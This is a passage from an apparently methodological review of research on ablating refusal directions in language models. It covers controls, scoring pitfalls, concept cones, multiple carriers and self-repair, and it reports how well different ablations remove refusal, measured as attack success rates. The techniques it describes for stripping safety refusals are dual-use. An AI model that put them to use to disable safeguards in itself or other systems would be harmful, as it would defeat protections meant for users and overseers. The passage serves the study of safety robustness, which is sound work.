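Some groups also multiply the removed component by a strength they choose. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) tried five strengths on Qwen3-8B. Most refusals persisted at the weakest, a middle strength eliminated them, and the strongest made the output less coherent. A result from a single strength could therefore reflect an ablation that was too weak, adequate or too strong, and refusals that persist because the ablation was too weak can be mistaken for robustness in the model.

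### Null directions

The usual control for an ablation is to remove a random direction instead. This shows whether a fall in refusal is specific to the chosen direction and, if refusal doesn't fall, whether the ablation did more than an irrelevant one would. In *Does a single direction mediate refusal?*, a small personal replication of Arditi and colleagues' experiment, Leung (2026) ablated a fitted direction in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and refusal of harmful prompts fell from 100% to 0%. With a random direction it stayed at 100%. Leung had set in advance how large the two differences had to be for the result to count.

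Ablating a random direction can itself weaken refusal. In *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026), it didn't change how often two larger Qwen3 models refused, but it raised the smallest model's attack success rate from 22% to 45%. A single random direction can also be unrepresentative. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) used ten and reported the range. It tested whether a model could tell that someone else had written the opening of its answer. Ablating the refusal direction had a larger effect than ablating any of the ten random directions in four models, but in Qwen3-14B a random direction had about the same effect.

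The more common problem is that random directions are too weak a baseline. In a residual stream with 4,096 entries, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/√4096, or 0.016, with any given carrier, so ablating it removes almost nothing of the carrier. A stricter null applies the same difference-in-means procedure to two sets of benign prompts, which gives a direction along which activations vary for reasons unrelated to harm.

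Foo and Lee (2026), in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, used both kinds of null. They studied models that take spoken requests, using 588 pairs of harmful and benign recordings, and measured a refusal margin, the log-odds that the answer begins with a refusing word rather than a complying one. In Qwen2.5-Omni, ablating the fitted direction at layer 16 lowered the margin by 7.10. Random directions changed it by at most 0.02. Eight directions fitted on benign against benign prompts changed it by 0.47 on average and 1.89 at most, a result Foo and Lee call ambiguous under the rule they had set beforehand.

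The choice of benign prompts mattered even more. The harmful requests were natural commands, while the benign ones came from templates, so the fitted direction partly reflected how the prompts were worded. When Foo and Lee refitted it with naturally worded benign prompts from XSTest, a set of safe requests that resemble dangerous ones, the effect shrank from 7.10 to 1.79. This is slightly smaller than the largest of the eight benign-against-benign effects, but still far above the refitted direction's effect of 0.03 at layer 8. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also took their harmless prompts from XSTest, which may partly explain why their ablation was weak even in the original Llama.

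The audio study includes two further controls on the ablation itself. In one, Foo and Lee ablated the direction and then added back the amount that each prompt originally had along it. This restored 95% of the lost margin, so the drop came from removing that component and not from general damage to the model. In the other, they measured how much of an ablation's effect reached the language model. Ablating a direction inside the audio encoder, which processes the sound, left the margin unchanged. But only 2–3% of the removed component would have passed through the encoder's final steps anyway, so the ablation barely changed what the language model received. They therefore treat the null result as uninformative, though without this check it would have looked like evidence that the encoder plays no part in refusal.

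### Fitting the direction twice

A direction fitted on a small set of prompts may depend heavily on those particular prompts. To check this, a researcher can split the data in half, fit a direction on each half, and test it on the other. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (Jalal-Kamali, 2026) does this with Llama-3.3-70B for a behaviour related to refusal: asking a clarifying question instead of answering a request with a mildly unkind or otherwise awkward premise. Each half contained 50 requests, and each direction was ablated at all 80 layers. The number of clarifying questions fell from 21 to 9 in one test and from 23 to 5 in the other. Ablating a random direction left 19 and 23, although it changed the wording of more than 40 of the 50 answers each time. This random ablation is a better control than one that changes nothing, because it altered the model's computation with little effect on the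 behaviour.

The two fitted directions had a cosine of 0.82. Jalal-Kamali also tried a regression-based estimate, which separated the two kinds of request about as well as the difference in means did. But the regression directions fitted to the two halves of the data had a cosine of only 0.29, so a direction that separates the requests well may still be unstable.

The cosine of 0.82 came from changing the prompts within a single model, yet it is almost the same as the cosine between the original Llama direction and the one after exposure. Comparisons between models therefore need care. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado used the same prompts at every checkpoint and found a cosine of 0.995 after distillation, so sampling noise probably doesn't explain their lower values. It might explain low values in a study that fits its two directions on different prompts.

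The cosine between two directions also doesn't show how well an ablation will work, so the researcher has to run the ablation to find out. Foo and Lee fitted one direction on spoken prompts and another on the same prompts as text, and the two had a cosine of 0.76. Ablating the text direction during spoken requests produced 99% of the effect of ablating the spoken direction, while ablating the spoken direction during text requests produced 73% of the effect of ablating the text direction.

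### A case where the same cut works

A null result is more credible if the same procedure has produced an effect somewhere else. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) first showed on standard prompts that removing its refusal direction lowered refusal and adding it raised refusal. On questions about hazardous knowledge, removing the direction then made refusal less likely when the questions were open-ended, but barely changed the probability of the correct letter when they were multiple-choice. Without the other results, a failed ablation could have explained the multiple-choice result.

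The natural positive control for a fine-tuned model is the model it came from. In the sequential fine-tuning study, this control supports the Llama results. With the same layer, prompts and scoring, ablation produced a relative fall in refusals of 69% in the original model and 65% after training on the tasks alone, so a bug in the ablation code can't explain the 6% fall after exposure. The control is much weaker in Mistral, where ablation removed only 42% of refusals in the original model, so a drop to 19% is hard to interpret. Even a strong positive control only shows that the procedure can work, and the procedure may still target the wrong place once fine-tuning has changed the model.

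### Scoring the answers

Searching for stock refusal phrases misses refusals that are worded differently. *Genesis Steering* (2026) scored 28,400 responses to benign requests and found refusals in 34.4% of them with a phrase search and 46.3% with a language model as judge. A phrase search can therefore make an ablation look successful when the model has only changed how it declines.

A phrase search can also count a broken model as compliant. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) checked a phrase search against an independent judge on 160 outputs. Agreement fell to 60% and then 50% at the two strongest interventions, where the outputs had degenerated into repetition. The search counted these outputs as answers because they contained no refusal phrases. Fair coin tosses would also agree with the judge about 50% of the time. The phrase search in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation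 via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) counts an answer as a successful attack only if it has at least ten characters, which excludes empty outputs but not a line of gibberish.

Judge models can make the opposite error. *Centered Ablation* (2026) ran two widely used classifiers on 120 degenerate outputs from an ablated Gemma-2-9B. Llama Guard labelled 98.3% of them harmful, and the HarmBench classifier 1.7%. The two agreed on fluent outputs. Depending on the classifier, the collapsed model appears either to have lost all its safeguards or to have resisted the attack completely. The choice of classifier also distorts comparisons between methods: under Llama Guard, the standard difference-in-means ablation scored 64.8% and a rival method 18.4%, but when only fluent outputs counted, the figures were 15.8% and 17.3%. The problem can affect a whole test, as with an adversarially fine-tuned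 Mistral-7B checkpoint whose outputs were all degenerate.

Judges sometimes measure something other than what their names suggest. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), a judge meant to detect successful attacks flagged 61–70% of ordinary benign prompts. It was in effect detecting any answer that wasn't a refusal. A second judge, meant to detect refusals, also counted outputs that only repeated the prompt. If an ablation left a model able only to repeat its prompts, that judge would count every output as a refusal, and refusal would appear to have survived completely.

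A third label for outputs that are neither a refusal nor an answer avoids much of this. *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) used one, and human raters agreed with its judge on 81.1% of outputs. That agreement is decent, but the error is not negligible when the result is a difference of a few points. People can be quite consistent on the simpler question of whether an output is a refusal. In *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (2025), which compares models before and after removing a refusal direction, two annotators agreed on 195 of 200 outputs, though these came from only ten prompts.

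### Too little refusal, or too much

If a model seldom refuses before ablation, its refusal rate can't fall much afterwards. Leung first tried Gemma 3 1B, which refused about 40% of harmful prompts. He had set a minimum of 50% beforehand, so he recorded the model as untestable and switched to Qwen. Foo and Lee required a model to refuse at least 70% of harmful requests and answer at least 80% of benign ones. Three of their five models met both conditions, and they had already excluded a sixth that refused almost nothing.

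A low baseline also inflates relative changes. Mistral refused only 15% of prompts to begin with, so its −29% after training on the tasks alone is a rise in refusal of roughly four percentage points, or two or three prompts in 60.

High baselines hide the effects of ablation. In the audio study, ablation lowered the refusal margin by similar amounts in several models but changed their answers to very different degrees.

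| Model | Margin before | Change in margin | Refusals that became harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 6.85 | −7.10 | 75% |
| DeSTA2.5 | 8.18 | −6.03 | 0% |
| Ultravox | 13.12 | −7.69 | 10% |

The ablation had no visible effect on DeSTA2.5's answers, but it removed most of the model's margin towards refusal, probably leaving it just on the refusing side. Foo and Lee took the two sets of numbers from separate runs, so the comparison is only suggestive. The margin also covers only the first word of an answer, and in Qwen2.5-Omni its sign matched the judges' labels for 70% of the ablated outputs. Reporting both measures lets readers distinguish an ablation that did nothing from one that weakened refusal too little to change the answers.

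### The minimum to report

A claim that a fine-tuned model is "robust to ablation" can't be interpreted without at least the following:

- refusal rates before and after the cut, on harmful prompts that played no part in fitting the direction, with the number of prompts and the refusal rate on harmless ones
- the model and prompts that supplied the direction, and whether the researchers searched the layers and token positions again after fine-tuning
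- the effect of the same cut on the original model
- the effect of several random directions and of at least one direction fitted on benign against benign prompts
- the average projection of harmless prompts onto the direction, or a repeat of the test with a reference value in place of zero
- the share of incoherent outputs, counted separately, and a human check of the scoring on ablated outputs
- a continuous measure, such as the refusal margin, alongside the count of refusals

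The Llama result after exposure meets several of these conditions. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado refitted the direction, tested it on held-out prompts and applied the same ablation to the original model. They also measured over-refusal, which rose from 4.8% to 24.9% on XSTest, so some of the surviving refusals may reflect a greater tendency to refuse in general. But they extracted the direction at only one layer, and nobody checked the judge's labels by hand. This is good evidence that the difference-in-means direction from layer 12 no longer controls most of this model's refusals, though some other single direction still might.

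## Testing for a second carrier of refusal

A difference-in-means direction combines the signals of all the carriers present where it was fitted. So, in the simplest case, a second carrier that the researcher didn't ablate in the same activations can't explain why a model keeps refusing after a well-fitted ablation.

### What one cut removes

As in the first two-entry example, ablating the difference-in-means direction r makes the harmful and harmless means coincide at the site (the layer and token position) where the researcher fitted it. The difference between them becomes:

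r − r̂(r̂·r) = 0

Suppose a stream has two entries, each a carrier, and activations average (2, 2) for harmful prompts and (0, 0) for harmless ones. The difference in means is then r = (2, 2), which points diagonally between the carriers. Ablating r moves the harmful mean to (0, 0), which removes the mean signal of both carriers at once. The researcher in the toy network, who knew about u but not v, couldn't have found u by taking a difference in means at a site that held both, because she would have got the diagonal.

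A linear classifier computes a weighted sum of the stream's entries plus a constant. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph et al., 2023) proves that no such classifier can beat a constant guess if and only if the classes have the same mean activation. The result applies to convex losses, such as the log loss commonly used to train classifiers. With a convex loss, a classifier's average loss on a class is at least its loss at the class's mean activation. If both classes have the same mean, the classifier can therefore do no better than if every prompt had that activation, in which case a constant guess is best. The theorem covers the standard ablation at the site where r was fitted, because projecting out the mean difference there makes the class means equal. The affine version also adds back a reference value, which shifts both classes equally and so keeps their means equal.

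A successful ablation therefore doesn't prove that a model had only one carrier of refusal. Each of the directions Arditi and colleagues found could combine several. A second linear carrier at the site where the direction was fitted also can't easily explain why refusal survives, since the ablation would have removed that carrier's mean signal too.

The number of carriers can depend on how we describe the network. The score in the redundant toy network is a sum, so we could equally say it has a single carrier, the diagonal. Calling u and v separate carriers only makes sense if something distinguishes them, such as prompts that activate one without the other, or different components that write or read them.

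### What the theorem leaves open

Equal means don't imply equal activations on individual prompts. Suppose half the harmful prompts have activation (4, 0) and half have (0, 4), so the harmful mean is still (2, 2). Removing the diagonal direction turns these activations into (2, −2) and (−2, 2). If a later layer adds the two entries, it gets 0 every time, and the model answers. But one entry is still 2 on every harmful prompt, so if the layer instead compares each entry separately with a threshold of 1, the model refuses, even though no prompt has a spare carrier. An MLP can make such comparisons because it is nonlinear.

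He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, found a related problem in image models. They used LEACE, which Belrose and colleagues designed to equalise the means while changing the activations as little as possible. In tests on 85 pairs of face-photograph attributes, an attribute often remained linearly readable within subgroups after its overall means had become equal, and this happened in all four models they tested. In chest X-rays, where chest tubes are strongly associated with collapsed lungs, a classifier could still detect the tube after erasure among patients with the same diagnosis. Ablating a refusal direction could likewise equalise the harmful and harmless means overall while leaving harm readable within a subgroup such as chemistry questions.

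The theorem also doesn't cover every measure of success. Suppose harmless prompts have the value 0 along some direction, while three-quarters of harmful prompts have the value 1 and the rest have −3. Both means are 0, so no linear classifier beats a constant guess on a convex loss. Yet a threshold at 0.5 correctly labels all the harmless prompts and three-quarters of the harmful ones. He and colleagues make the same point about AUROC, which measures how well a classifier ranks positive examples above negative ones.

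Ablating r makes the class means exactly equal only on the data used to fit r. A linear classifier trained on the ablated activations from that data is mathematically guaranteed to perform at chance, so this result gives no evidence about whether a second carrier exists. The test needs new prompts and a nonlinear classifier as well.

The guarantee also holds only at the layer and token position where r was computed. Researchers usually take r from one layer and ablate it everywhere, but at another layer or position the means may differ along another direction. If the cosine between the two directions is 0.8, ablating r leaves a mean difference 0.6 times as long as the original. Ablating the difference-in-means directions from several layers might remove what is left, but Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues found in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* that this worked no better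 than ablating a single direction, so leftover signal at other layers probably wasn't sustaining refusal in their case.

### Evidence that the model uses a direction

A classifier may still detect harm in a model's representations after an ablation, but the information it detects isn't necessarily a carrier of refusal. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested this distinction in *Amnesic Probing* using BERT, an early language model that fills in missing words. They removed a property, such as a word's part of speech, from the model's representations and measured how much its predictions changed. A classifier's accuracy at detecting a property was not correlated with how much the model's predictions depended on that property. A model may therefore represent harm in several places and use only one of them to decide whether to refuse.

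To show that a candidate direction carries refusal, researchers have to ablate it and check whether refusal falls. In each-alone ablation, they ablate one candidate at a time. In cumulative ablation, they ablate the first, then the first two, and so on. Candidates are redundant only if refusal persists when each is ablated alone and fails when they are ablated together.

Cumulative ablation by itself is weak evidence of several carriers. Suppose a single carrier holds 2 units of refusal signal, the model refuses when more than 1 unit remains, and a researcher has found three orthogonal directions that each have a cosine of about 0.45 with the carrier. Ablating each direction removes about a fifth of the original amount, so one, two and three ablations leave 1.6, 1.2 and 0.8 units. Refusal survives each ablation alone and fails after all three, as if there were several carriers, but the researcher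 has only found three poor estimates of one carrier. Before concluding that there are several, she should check whether ablating a single better-chosen direction also stops refusal.

### Directions that each stop refusal

Wollschläger and colleagues search for refusal directions by gradient descent instead of taking the difference in mean activations. They adjust a direction until removing it makes the model answer harmful requests, adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones, and removing it barely changes the answers to harmless requests. These directions are more precise than the difference-in-means direction. On TruthfulQA, Gemma 2 2B scored 55.8 without intervention, 51.4 after removing a direction found by gradient descent, and 47.8 after removing the difference-in-means direction. Removing the difference-in-means direction therefore seems to take out more than is needed to suppress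 refusal.

They then looked for sets of orthogonal directions b₁, …, b_N such that every combination of the form

λ₁b₁ + … + λ_N b_N (no λ negative, at least one positive)

also controls refusal. Such a set of combinations forms a cone, which they call a concept cone. To test each cone, they sampled 256 directions from it and measured the attack success rate after ablating each one. They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, which came from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. The weakest directions in a cone got worse as its dimension grew, and they did so faster in the smaller Qwen2.5 models.

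Ablating any one direction in a five-dimensional refusal cone tends to stop refusal, so many directions are each necessary on the prompts where their removal works. This is closer to the opposite of fivefold redundancy, in which ablating any one of five carriers would leave refusal intact. The directions could act in series, or their contributions could only just add up to a refusal. The ablations could also all disrupt the same carrier further downstream.

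Wollschläger and colleagues found evidence that refusal directions can interfere with each other even when they are orthogonal. They searched for a refusal direction orthogonal to the difference-in-means direction and tracked both through the layers on 128 harmful prompts. Ablating either one reduced how strongly later activations aligned with the other. Orthogonality guarantees independence only at the point of ablation. If a later block reads the first direction and writes the second, ablating the first also reduces the second.

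They therefore introduced a stricter condition, representational independence. Directions λ and μ are representationally independent if, at every layer considered,

cos(x, μ) = cos(x_{−λ}, μ) and cos(x, λ) = cos(x_{−μ}, λ)

Here x is the activation in the normal run and x_{−λ} is the activation at the same layer after λ is ablated. The condition means that ablating one direction doesn't change how strongly activations align with the other. In practice, the search penalises changes in these cosines at the last token of the prompt, so the independence is approximate.

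A backup or a counterweight would fail the condition of representational independence, because cutting u changes the amount along v. Redundant carriers would pass it, but so would carriers in series, where refusal requires both u and v, because cutting u can stop refusal while leaving v unchanged. Representational independence therefore makes it less likely that one direction compensates for the other, but it doesn't establish that either can sustain refusal alone.

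Wollschläger and colleagues found several directions that were representationally independent of the difference-in-means direction and of one another. Each raised the attack success rate much more than a random direction did, though the later ones were weaker. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating these directions together raised the rate with each one added. With four or more, the rate was higher than from ablating the difference-in-means direction, although the gains were shrinking by then.

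They conclude that several independent mechanisms drive refusal. The result suggests that the directions aren't just copies of one another, but it doesn't show redundancy. As with Coalson and Hong's models, additive effects or differences between prompts could also explain the steady rise. There is some evidence for differences between prompts. With few attempts, choosing the best of several cone directions for each prompt worked better than repeatedly sampling answers with one direction ablated. Establishing redundancy would require counting refusals prompt by prompt after the separate and joint cuts.

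Wollschläger and colleagues acknowledge that their search may also fail to find fully distinct mechanisms. They produced the target answers by ablating the difference-in-means direction, then optimised every new direction towards those same answers. The directions they found could therefore be several ways to disrupt one mechanism.

### Minor directions that feed a main one

Other evidence suggests a dependence between directions that resembles the series arrangement. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to refuse jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The average harmfulness score of its answers to these prompts fell from 0.65 to 0.05. The researchers fitted a linear map from the activations before fine-tuning to those after, then split the change into orthogonal directions ordered by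 size.

In the later layers, the largest direction predicted refusal about as well as a trained probe did. Smaller directions responded to particular features of a prompt. One in layer 14, for example, responded to words that set up a fictional or hypothetical situation, and another was involved in recognising one kind of automated attack.

Pan and colleagues also estimated how much each direction contributed to the main direction in layer 25. Layer 14's main direction scored 0.517, while two of its minor directions scored 0.094 and 0.086. The direction that responded to hypothetical wording scored −0.108, so it worked slightly against the main one. If the minor directions are earlier steps in the same process and affect refusal mostly through the main direction, they can't replace it once a researcher has removed it. However, these scores come from a method that divides an activation's size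 among its inputs, so they are weaker evidence than an ablation would be.

The method also covers only what fine-tuning changed. Pan and colleagues point out that it can miss features the model already had, such as an ability to recognise toxic content. It could therefore miss a second carrier that existed before the extra safety training, even if that carrier kept the model refusing after ablation.

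### Different reasons for refusing

A model can refuse because a request is dangerous, because it lacks the necessary information, or because it can't do what the user asks. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues extracted difference-in-means directions for eleven such categories in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B. In Gemma, the cosines between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly orthogonal. Adding almost any of the directions made the models refuse nearly everything, including benign requests, but the wording varied by direction, from moral objections to statements that the model isn't human.

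Ablation gave less uniform results. The table shows the share of previously refused prompts that each model stopped refusing after one direction was ablated.

| Source of the direction | Qwen-7B-Chat | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Gemma-2-9B-it |
|---|---|---|---|
| General safety prompts | 12.5% | 14.1% | 1.8% |
| Hate speech | 6.5% | 19.1% | 0.4% |
| Assistance with crime | 48.3% | 39.1% | 14.1% |
| Requests beyond the model's abilities | 0.9% | 14.5% | 3.1% |
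| Benign prompts that look dangerous | 73.5% | 32.9% | 4.0% |
| Mixture of all eleven categories | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |

A single shared carrier of refusal would produce much the same single-category results as several carriers. Suppose that each category's direction is the sum of a shared part and a specific part of equal length, with all the parts at right angles to one another. The cosine between any two categories is then 0.5, close to what Joad and colleagues found. Ablating one category's direction removes only half of the shared signal. Averaging all eleven directions keeps the shared part and shrinks the specific parts, so ablating the average removes eleven-twelfths of the shared signal. The model might well keep refusing when one category's direction is ablated but stop when the average is ablated.

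Eleven separate carriers would fit the results less well. If each category had its own orthogonal carrier with its own threshold, ablating the average would leave ten-elevenths of the relevant signal on each prompt, and refusal should mostly survive. The success of the mixed direction supports Joad and colleagues' view that the categories share a common core. They also used sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to break activations down into a small number of active features, and found that a small set of features recurred across categories, alongside many that were specific to a few.

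They report that removing the general safety direction makes safety refusals collapse, while 30–50% of refusals survive on requests that are incomplete or beyond the model's abilities. This is hard to reconcile with their finding that removing the same direction ended only 1.8% of Gemma's refusals on the combined test set, where six of the eleven categories concern safety or content policy. If the 30–50% figure is right, the surviving refusals show different behaviours, such as asking for missing information, rather than a spare mechanism for refusing harmful requests.

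### Two circuits or two classifiers

Two kinds of refusal may share most of their mechanisms even when they respond to different ablations. In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, Khindkar and Povarova (2026) compared refusals of harmful requests with refusals to reveal the system prompt or similar information about the model. In Gemma-2-9B, they found a direction for each at layer 20, with a cosine similarity of 0.25 between the two. They then switched off the 250 sparse-autoencoder features most associated with each kind of prompt.

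| Features switched off | Refusal of harmful prompts | Refusal of prompts about the model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Harmful-content features | 55% | 100% |
| Self-reference features | 95% | 35% |

Each intervention mainly affected its own category. Khindkar and Povarova consider two explanations. The model could have two independent refusal circuits, or two upstream classifiers could feed a single refusal mechanism. Both explanations fit the table, because disabling one classifier would still let the other trigger the shared mechanism.

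To choose between these explanations, Khindkar and Povarova repeated the intervention at layers 9, 20 and 31 and scored the answers for compliance from 0 to 5. At layer 9, switching off the harmful-content features had almost no effect on harmful prompts, while switching off the self-reference features raised compliance on self-reference prompts by 0.35. At layer 20, the harmful-content features had the larger effect, 0.85 compared with 0.20 for the self-reference features. Khindkar and Povarova take these differences across layers as evidence for two circuits.

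That conclusion seems premature, because two classifiers could form at different depths and still feed the same mechanism. The result at layer 31 points towards a shared mechanism, since switching off the harmful-content features there raised compliance by 0.75 on harmful prompts and by 0.65 on prompts about the model. The paper's suggested explanation is that layer 31 handles the language of refusal, which would itself be a later stage shared by both kinds of refusal. The study tested only three of the model's 42 layers, with 10 to 20 prompts per category in these ablations, and the confidence interval for the 0.65 increase runs from 0.05 to 1.35. A better test would look for a late component whose removal stops both kinds of refusal, then check that it isn't needed for ordinary answers.

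They also found that a direction can change how a model refuses without changing whether it refuses. Adding the harmful-content direction to prompts about the model raised the rate of words such as "harmful" and "illegal" from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens, while more than 80% of the answers remained refusals. Random directions gave rates of 1.13 to 2.16. The fall from 100% to 35% in the table partly reflects a change in wording. When a language model judged the answers instead, formal refusals fell only from 65% to 40%, and deflections rose from 35% to 50%.

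Neither explanation makes the two mechanisms redundant for harmful requests. If they were redundant, the self-reference mechanism would keep the model refusing these requests after the harmful-content mechanism was switched off, but 45% of the refusals disappeared while the self-reference features were still active. Testing whether those features sustained any of the remaining 55% would require switching off both sets of features together.

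### The stock refusal goes and the warning stays

A change of wording can also make an ablation appear to have removed a model's safety behaviour when it hasn't. In *Perturbation Probing*, Liu, Li and Wu (2026) ranked the MLP neurons of Qwen3-4B by their influence on whether an answer opens with a refusing or a complying word. The top 50, out of about 350,000, were all in the last seven of the model's 36 layers. Disabling them reduced the gap between the model's scores for refusing and complying openings by 56.6% on 200 test prompts, while disabling 50 random neurons changed it by 0.2%.

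With the 50 neurons disabled, the model replaced its stock refusal with a warning that the request was illegal or unethical on 296 of 520 harmful prompts. It gave hedged answers that were hard to classify on another 96 and complied with only three, adding disclaimers each time. The warnings persisted even when Liu and colleagues disabled 500 neurons. They conclude that the 50 neurons control a thin layer of refusal phrasing over a more robust tendency to warn about harm, which the model learned before safety training.

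This is one of the better candidates for a second carrier if the behaviour of interest is withholding harmful material. Qwen3-4B withheld it with a stock refusal before the 50 neurons were removed, and with a warning afterwards. But removing those neurons alone can't show whether the warning mechanism was already active, as redundancy requires. The researcher would also have to disable whatever produces the warnings, both with the neurons intact and with them removed, and measure its activity in a normal run. If the behaviour of interest is the stock refusal itself, the ablation mostly succeeded, and the warning is a different behaviour.

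Liu and colleagues also report a result that seems to conflict with the three cases of compliance in 520. On the prompts they had used to find the neurons, 12 of 14 refusals changed to compliance after the same cut. They scored only the first 60 tokens of those answers and may have counted warnings as compliance. Neither figure is safe to use without checking what the scorer counted.

The 50 neurons don't look redundant with one another. The joint effect of disabling two of the most important ones differed by about 2% on average from the sum of their separate effects. If each could fully replace the other, disabling either alone would have done almost nothing.

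A failed neuron ablation is also weak evidence that refusal has several carriers. The same procedure had no effect in Gemma-2-9B, no matter how many neurons Liu and colleagues disabled. Yet Joad and colleagues' mixed direction ended 81.1% of refusals in the instruction-tuned version of that model. Many neurons can write to one direction, so refusal can be spread across neurons and still lie along a single direction in the residual stream.

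### Why one direction works in some models and fails in others

Arditi and colleagues sharply reduced refusal by ablating one direction in models of up to 72 billion parameters. In *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, Winninger found that a single direction failed in newer models with only 8 and 14 billion parameters. The table gives attack success rates for the Qwen3 family. For the last two columns, Winninger fitted a nonlinear classifier to the activations and took the directions along which its output changed fastest.

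| Model | No ablation | Difference-in-means direction | One classifier direction | Five classifier directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 20% | 80% | 73% | 94% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2% | 51% | 52% | 92% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 7% | 20% | 73% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0% | 6% | 6% | 19% |

Winninger concludes that refusal in large reasoning models occupies a multi-dimensional subspace. In the 8B model, the first classifier direction achieved only 20% alone, the other four worked much less well without it, and all five together reached 73%. This pattern resembles redundancy, but a poorly estimated single carrier could also produce it, as in the earlier example with three cuts. Redundant carriers should each be able to trigger refusal at the strengths the model normally uses, but the extra directions did badly when Winninger added them to harmless prompts. The second caused some refusals but soon made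 the output incoherent, and the third, fourth and fifth had little or no effect.

Model size alone can't explain the conflict, since the ablation worked in a 72-billion-parameter model. It also sometimes works in Qwen3-8B. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, removing one difference-in-means direction ended most of that model's refusals. The conflict must therefore come from the studies' prompts, directions or scoring, all of which clearly differ.

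- Winninger counted an attack as successful only if the model agreed to answer and gave harmful information. An evasive or useless answer would count as a failed attack, but it might not count as a refusal.
- The unaltered Qwen3-8B had an attack success rate of 0% on Winninger's prompts, whereas it refused only 60.0% of the prompts in the other study. Requests that it refuses more firmly may need a more complete ablation.
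- Winninger chose layers for the classifier method by how accurately the classifier separated harmful from harmless prompts. Arditi and colleagues chose theirs by the effect of the ablation on refusal. The layer where harm is easiest to read needn't be the one where cutting it matters most.

A thorough search may also matter more in newer models. Wollschläger and colleagues found that in many models, especially the Qwen2.5 family, most candidate difference-in-means directions could not be ablated without unacceptable side effects. When few candidates are suitable, a researcher who tries only one or two layers will often miss them.

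The 14B result remains difficult to explain. Ablating five directions achieved only 19%, and computing separate directions for different topics reached 12%. The ablations did lower the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, for reasons Winninger couldn't identify. The model may have carriers that none of these methods found, or later layers may be compensating for the ablated directions. The most useful next step would be to repeat Arditi and colleagues' full search on Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, counting refusals, harmful answers and incoherent outputs separately. If the best single direction still failed, it would be worth ablating the candidate carriers individually and together on the same prompts.

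## Testing whether later layers compensate

If ablating a refusal direction makes later layers write more towards refusal, a model can keep refusing even if no second representation carried refusal before the ablation. Later layers compensate for ablations in this way when a model recalls a fact or predicts a name, but there is much less evidence that they do so for refusal.

### The Hydra effect

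McGrath and colleagues studied a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They compared each layer's direct and total effects on the model's top prediction. To measure the direct effect, they passed the layer's output straight to the final step that turns the residual stream into logits, the scores for each possible next token. To measure the total effect, they replaced the layer's output with its output on a different prompt and recorded the change in the logit.

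For most prompts and layers, replacing a layer did less damage than its direct effect suggested, even though the replacement could also disrupt later computations. To find out why, the researchers recorded every layer's direct effect in a clean run, replaced one attention layer, and recorded the direct effects again. When they replaced attention layer 18, the direct effect of attention layer 20 rose substantially, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They called this the Hydra effect. Many late MLPs also pushed the top prediction down in the clean run, and did so less after the replacement.

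These responses were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost logit. The balance shifted with depth, and at layer 23 of 32 nearly all the compensation came from the MLPs lowering the logit less than usual. DeepMind trained this model without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Dropout therefore can't be the whole reason models learn to compensate, though earlier researchers had suspected it was the cause.

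Partial compensation could preserve a refusal. Suppose a model's refusal margin is 10 and an ablation directly removes 15. Without compensation, the margin would be −5 and the model would answer. If later layers restore 70% of the loss, the margin is 5.5 and the model refuses.

### Single heads and the final rescaling

Replacing a whole layer is a drastic intervention, so Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated individual attention heads instead. They used ordinary text and models from several families, including Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama. They defined

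self-repair = (change in the correct token's logit) − (change in the head's direct effect)

If ablation removes a direct effect of 0.5 but the logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in later layers were partly repaired on average, but the amount varied greatly between tokens. Some tokens showed almost no repair, while on others the model's prediction improved after the ablation. An average like McGrath and colleagues' 70% is therefore a poor predictor of self-repair on a particular harmful prompt.

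Some of the repair came from the model's normalisation. Before computing logits, a transformer divides the residual stream by a scaling factor S that is proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head's output usually shortens the stream, which lowers the factor to S′ and magnifies whatever is left:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × (original logit) + (S/S′) × (change in direct effect)

If the original logit is 15, the ratio S/S′ is 1.02 and the direct effect changes by −0.5, the logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. The 2% rescaling offsets more than half the loss, even though no later component changed its output. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. They regard this as a rough figure, and elsewhere they give it as a share of the self-repair, which is a different quantity.

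The final rescaling alone can't keep a model refusing. In Llama models, it divides the logits of refusing and complying words by the same positive number, so it can change the size of the gap between them but not which is larger. Rescaling inside earlier layers could matter more, since it changes the inputs to their nonlinear blocks.

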